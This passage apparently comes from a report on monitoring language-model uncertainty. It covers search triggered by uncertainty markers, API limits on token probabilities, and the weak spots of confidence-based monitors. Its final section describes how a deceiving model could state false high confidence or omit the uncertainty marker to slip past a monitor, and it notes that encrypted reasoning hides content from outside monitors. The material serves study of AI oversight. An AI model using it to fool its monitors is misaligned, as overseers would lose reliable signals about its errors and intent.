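The marker can also trigger a search for evidence. In a test on five sets of factual questions, the trained model searched on 61% of the questions and got 41% of its answers exactly right. The untrained model got 28% right when it searched every time. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the marker, because training also improved the model's answers. A version trained to state its confidence at the end got 42% right while searching on only 48% of the questions.

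### What commercial interfaces expose

TRACE and full-response entropy require probabilities for every token they cover, including reasoning tokens. Commercial interfaces often don't provide these probabilities. According to OpenAI's API reference for *Create chat completion*, the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Developers' reports are more detailed but less authoritative. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted token probabilities as a confidence signal. The interface did not support them for reasoning output, so the user set the reasoning effort to "none". Even then, the list of probabilities came back empty when the user required a fixed output format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user could get the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but the same request failed for GPT-5.4 mini.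 That request also asked for the reasoning in encrypted form, which an outside monitor couldn't read.

If the same restriction applies to GPT-6 Astra, which does not accept "none", its users can't get token probabilities at all.

Google's support for returning token probabilities has also changed. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Vertex AI platform would return the probabilities of each chosen token and its top alternatives. Later, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted an error message indicating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support these probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported being unable to get them from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

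Without token probabilities, a monitor can still compare several answers or use a stated confidence or marker. With open weights, it can use all the methods above.

### Confident errors and deception

These scores detect a model's uncertainty about its answer, so they miss confident errors. In the first example above, the 80 missed errors are the ones in which the model was most confident. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch some of them but would also flag many more right answers, and catching the rest requires outside evidence.

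A monitor can't identify intent or deception from the scores alone. Suppose a model works out that the answer is B, but its prompt instructs it to answer A. It may then assign A a probability of 0.99. A model that calculated A by mistake could produce the same score, and so could a model answering a question where A is correct. Low confidence is also ambiguous, since an even split between A and B could reflect doubt about the facts or about whether to follow the instruction.

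To detect deception, a monitor would need evidence that the model's answer conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. Probes can sometimes identify an answer before it appears in the written reasoning, but this alone doesn't show deception, because the model may have recalled the answer immediately and then explained it. A model that is hiding something could also state high confidence or leave out the uncertainty marker.
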